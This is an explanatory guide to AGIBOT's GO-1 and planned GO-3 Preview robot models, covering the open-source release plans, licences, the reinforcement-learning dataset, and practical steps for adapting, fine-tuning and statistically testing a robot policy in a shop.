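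Combining a general-purpose planner with a robot model suits a shop, where most movements are familiar but orders and obstacles keep changing. The robot model must already do the individual steps reliably, because planning can't help if the robot can't grip a cup. Before choosing GO-3 Preview, a buyer should test it on the shop's own tasks with and without a general planner, and also test the planner with a cheaper robot model. The buyer can then compare success rates, waiting times and total cost per completed job to judge whether GO-3 Preview is worth its price.

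## Obtaining the model and adapting it to another robot

To run such a comparison, a buyer needs the model, which AGIBOT has so far only promised to release. According to Lu, Yao Maoqing said the company plans to open GO-3 Preview and Genie Master in full by the end of 2026. East Money's *智元发布业界首个具身智能原生操作系统灵渠OS1.0* (2026) reports the same deadline for Lingqu OS 1.0, AGIBOT's operating system for robots. A DoNews column of 20 November still described all three releases as plans, and they appear to be pending as of 5 December. Buyers can check for them on the AgiBot-World pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, where GO-1 appeared.

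AGIBOT has been most specific about Lingqu, which connects cameras, sensors and other devices to the robot's software. ITBear's *智元发布具身智能原生OS灵渠1.0，年底全面开源* (2026) reports that the release will contain about 200 million lines of code and more than 5,000 software packages, with the tools to build them. The code is roughly five times the size of the Linux kernel, so much of it is probably existing open-source software that AGIBOT has bundled. A policy that also ran on other makers' robots, as GO-1 did, would not need Lingqu.

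AGIBOT is donating Lingqu to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation that thanked the company at a ceremony in Zhengzhou on 20 November, according to CNFOL's *凝聚开源同行力量！开放原子开源基金会举行2026年度新增捐赠人致谢仪式* (2026). The ceremony does not show that anyone can download version 1.0. Ziniu News reported that AGIBOT was already calling Lingqu an open-source system in an open letter to developers in June, so the label alone is weak evidence of what is available.

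### What "fully open source" could include

For GO-3 Preview, AGIBOT has announced a deadline but no list of files and no licence. The value of the release depends on which of these parts it contains:

| Part | What a user can do with it | What is impossible or difficult without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the trained parameters) | Run the model and train it further | Any use of GO-3 Preview outside AGIBOT's own services |
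| Code for running the model | Turn images and an instruction into actions | Using the weights, unless someone rebuilds the network exactly |
| Normalisation statistics | Convert the model's outputs into real joint angles | Running the model as released, without fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning code | Adapt the model to another robot or job | Repeating AGIBOT's method, including KASO, without rewriting it |
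| Pre-training code and data | Repeat the training or change the encoder | Checking whether a "new" test task was in the training data |
| Benchmark checkpoints | Rerun the tests behind the three first places | Confirming those results |
| A licence for commercial use | Put the robot to work in a business | Paid work without a separate agreement |

A team usually fine-tunes its general model before a benchmark test, so others cannot reproduce the score from the general model alone. OpenGalaxea, which publishes the robot model G0.5, released the version it used for RoboDojo separately, in *G05 RoboDojo Checkpoints and Training Assets*. Its page for the main model also supplies normalisation statistics. The licence for each file there depends on when it was added, so a company should record which version it downloaded.

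AGIBOT has used the phrase "fully open source" before, for its simulator Genie Sim 3.0, where it covered the simulated objects, the datasets and the evaluation code, according to GamesBeat's *Agibot unveils Genie Sim 3.0 open-source robot simulation platform*. A robot model is harder to open completely because it often contains other companies' work. The base weights of Genie Envisioner, for example, keep the licence of the video generator LTX-Video, while AgiBot-World puts the rest under its own terms. If GO-3 Preview contains a vision-language model from another company, as GE-Act 2.0 does, that company's licence will matter too.

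The DoNews column argues that AGIBOT's motive is to collect data. If many companies adapt GO-3 Preview to their own sites, AGIBOT could use their recordings to improve the next version, but nothing in the plan obliges them to send any. The column also compares AGIBOT with Google, which gives Android away and earns money from related services. AGIBOT has no such services yet, but it could charge for post-training, simulation tools or maintenance, which might make the free model expensive to adapt.

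### The release of GO-1

AGIBOT presented GO-1 in March 2025 and released its weights on 19 September, just over six months later. The deadline for GO-3 Preview allows about nine weeks. AgiBot-World, the project's GitHub repository, lists the full GO-1 model, a lighter version called GO-1 Air that leaves out the latent planner, a fine-tuning script, and examples for several robots and simulators. It does not list code for repeating the pre-training. The repository also links to the full dataset of 1,003,672 recordings, about 43.8 terabytes in size.

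GO-1 is released under the CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence. Users may change the model and pass it on if they credit the developers and share their version under the same terms, but they may not use it commercially. A laboratory can therefore study GO-1 freely, but a shop would need AGIBOT's permission to use it to serve customers. If GO-3 Preview comes with the same terms, outsiders could test AGIBOT's claims, but most of the businesses the company hopes to reach could not use the model without permission.

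AGIBOT trained GO-1 only on its G1 robot, then tested it on robots from AgileX, ARX and Franka. In a press release carried by Mammoth Times, *AgiBot Has Built an Open-Source Ecosystem Supporting Data Collection and Deployment* (2025), the company calls the model's portability excellent. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), written by four of the developers, reports that the model learned to fold cloth on new types of robot from fewer than 200 demonstrations, but gives no success rate. On RoboDojo, with 100 demonstrations for most tasks, GO-1's success rate was under 1%. Those tasks are hard for every model, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a buyer should not expect 200 demonstrations to be enough for every job.

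The developers mainly learned that the model's accuracy matters less than whether the whole process from recording to movement works. A model that is 10% more accurate will still fail every time if the robot misinterprets its coordinates.

### Recordings for reinforcement learning

On 31 August 2026, AGIBOT released the first batch of its reinforcement-learning dataset, which contains 11,430 recordings of real robots across 14 kinds of task and over 98,000 labels for key moments, according to TMTPost's *智元开源AGIBOT WORLD第三期强化学习数据集，首批开放超1.1万条交互轨迹* (2026). That is an average of about 816 recordings per kind of task and between eight and nine labels per recording.

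Ziniu News reports that when a person took over during an attempt, AGIBOT kept both the model's behaviour before the takeover and the correction. The labels mark progress, errors and outside disturbances.

Researchers can use these labels to train a reward model, a network that judges how well an attempt is going. If P is its estimate of progress from 0 to 1, the value of one second of movement could be:

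r = P(images after the movement) − P(images before it)

Suppose a robot is plugging in a network cable. If it lines up the plug and P rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the movement scores 0.15. If the plug then slips and P falls to 0.40, that movement scores −0.35. Training can reinforce the first movement and discourage the second, even though both belong to the same failed attempt. FERT, the fleet method, could not do this because it had only one label for the whole attempt.

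A reward model trained on 14 tasks may be inaccurate on other tasks or with differently placed cameras. The recorded actions are also of limited use to a robot with different arms. For most users, the dataset is therefore better for developing a training method than for training their own robot. Neither TMTPost nor Ziniu News gives the licence.

### Matching the cameras and the actions

AGIBOT has not documented how to adapt GO-3 Preview, so the steps below follow GO-1, and anything specific to a world-action model is inferred from GE-Act 2.0. Owners of an AGIBOT G1 had an easier route with GO-1 because the company's Genie Studio platform came with the model and tools already connected.

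A shop that wants another maker's two-armed robot to put cups on a shelf would need to give GO-1 one image from above, one from each wrist, the instruction, the joint positions and the control frequency. GE-Act 2.0 also uses a learned code for each type of robot, so an unfamiliar robot would probably need a new code as well as new training.

Timing is a common source of mistakes. GO-1 learned from recordings at 30 actions a second and produces actions in chunks of 30, enough for one second. For a simulated robot recorded at 10 actions a second, AgiBot-World changes both the frequency and the chunk size to 10, so a chunk still lasts one second. If an engineer changed the frequency but left the chunk size at 30, the robot would act for three seconds on old images. If the robot carried out actions meant for 10 a second at 30 a second, its arms would move three times as fast as intended.

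The best test at this stage is to replay a demonstration without the model. An operator steers the robot through the task, puts every object back where it started and has the robot repeat the recorded actions. OpenDriveLab found errors of 1 to 10 millimetres between a demonstration and its replay, enough to make a robot drop a screw. If the robot misses an object during the replay, the fault is in the controller, the calibration or the coordinates, and more training will not fix it.

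Replaying a recording doesn't use the cameras, so it can't reveal swapped left and right wrist images. The sign of that mistake is that the robot replays recordings correctly but reaches with the wrong hand when the model controls it.

### Collecting demonstrations

A reasonable first batch is 100 to 200 demonstrations per task, judging by GO-1's folding test and RoboDojo. If each takes a minute, 200 demonstrations contain a little over three hours of movement. For AgiBot World, AGIBOT collected a small set first, trained a policy on it, watched where the policy failed and then changed how the rest were collected, as OpenDriveLab describes. This way, a fault shared by all the recordings can be found before 1,000 have been made.

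Demonstrations that look successful can still contain such faults. If operators wait a moment before they start, the recordings begin with still images paired with no movement, and the model learns to stay frozen at the start of the task. Cutting the still frames fixes this.

Another fault appeared when a robot scanned goods at a supermarket checkout. The cameras showed the same scene after each item, so the model could not identify which items it had already scanned. As in the bottle problem, one image had several correct next actions. This fault shows up as a repeated or skipped step. The shop could make progress visible, for instance by having the robot move each scanned item to a tray. GE-Act 2.0 also plans from the current images only, so it would probably have the same difficulty. GO-3 Preview may too, unless Genie Master keeps track of the steps.

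Operators also differ in speed and in the paths they choose. OpenDriveLab found that different paths help the model learn because they show several valid ways to do the job, while different speeds mostly make learning harder. An improved model, GO-1-Pro, filters out the speed differences. A small shop can get part of the benefit by asking its operators to work at a similar pace.

The developers also had a second person disturb the demonstration by moving objects, changing the light or switching the instruction halfway through, so each recording shows the operator recovering from these disturbances.

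### Fine-tuning

GO-1 has about 3 billion parameters, AgiBot-World's *GO-1* model card shows, and stores each in two bytes. The weights therefore take up about 6 gigabytes. AgiBot-World gives these requirements:

| Use of GO-1 | Graphics memory | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | About 7 GB | RTX 4090 |
| Fine-tuning only the action part | About 24 GB | RTX 4090 |
| Fine-tuning everything | About 70 GB | A100 80GB or H100 |

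The fine-tuning figures assume the computer processes 16 examples at a time. Full fine-tuning needs ten times as much memory as running the model because the computer must also store a correction for every parameter and the intermediate results for each example. The developers recommend full fine-tuning if the hardware allows, but they do not give a training time.

GE-Act 2.0's planner, inverse dynamics model and vision-language model have about 5.8 billion parameters in total. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 11.5 gigabytes, not counting working memory. GO-3 Preview may well be larger, so a shop that chooses a graphics card based on GO-1's figures could end up with too little memory.

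A world-action model could make some of the data easier to collect, because its inverse dynamics model could learn how the new robot's joints move from failed attempts and aimless movements. The planner would still need video with instructions to learn what the new arms look like during the task. If AGIBOT released the weights without the code for KASO, a user could still train each network separately on recorded futures, but the two networks might then work together less well.

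After training, engineers should run an open-loop test before the model controls the robot. They give the model recorded images and compare the actions it predicts with the recorded ones. A large error on the model's own training data usually comes from a fault in the dataset, the data-loading program or the training settings. A small error shows only that the model has learned the recordings, which it may have memorized.

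### Testing in new scenes

Before collecting any demonstrations, the shop should reserve some cups, shelf positions and lighting conditions for testing. If the robot succeeds in the familiar scenes but fails in the new ones, it has memorised the demonstrations and needs more varied ones. If it fails in both, it makes sense to go back to the replay and the open-loop test first.

GO-1's software lets a robot without a powerful graphics card send images to a model on another computer. A slow connection usually shows up as pauses between the robot's movements, which would not appear in the open-loop test.

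OpenDriveLab warns that changes in light or object position can shift a success rate by 5%, enough to hide a 2% improvement. Its team controls the lighting and measures the position of every object with rulers. A shop can do something similar by writing down 20 new scenes, recreating each one for both models and alternating between the models.

The number of trials n that each model needs depends on the success rates p₁ and p₂:

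n ≈ 7.84 · ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

A shop needs about 60 trials per model to tell a 70% success rate from 90%, about 290 to tell 70% from 80%, and about 8,100 to tell 70% from 72%, so it should ignore a two-point difference. These counts give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Deciding whether to learn from deployment

Learning on site is worthwhile if the robot already does most of the job and keeps failing in the same few ways. If failures come from a loose camera or a gripper that is too narrow, the robot will only collect more recordings of the same problem.

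If AGIBOT releases Genie Master and it works with other makers' robots, a shop with one robot should start with stored strategies, because they are easier to undo than retraining. For faults in the movement itself, human corrections are safer than fleet training, which can make performance worse when there are only a few robots.

Retraining can make the robot worse at other tasks, so the shop should keep its test scenes and the old model. After each update, it should repeat the earlier tests and go back to the old model if the success rate falls. Before deployment, it should also check whether the licence or any AGIBOT service involves sending the company recordings, which may show customers and staff.
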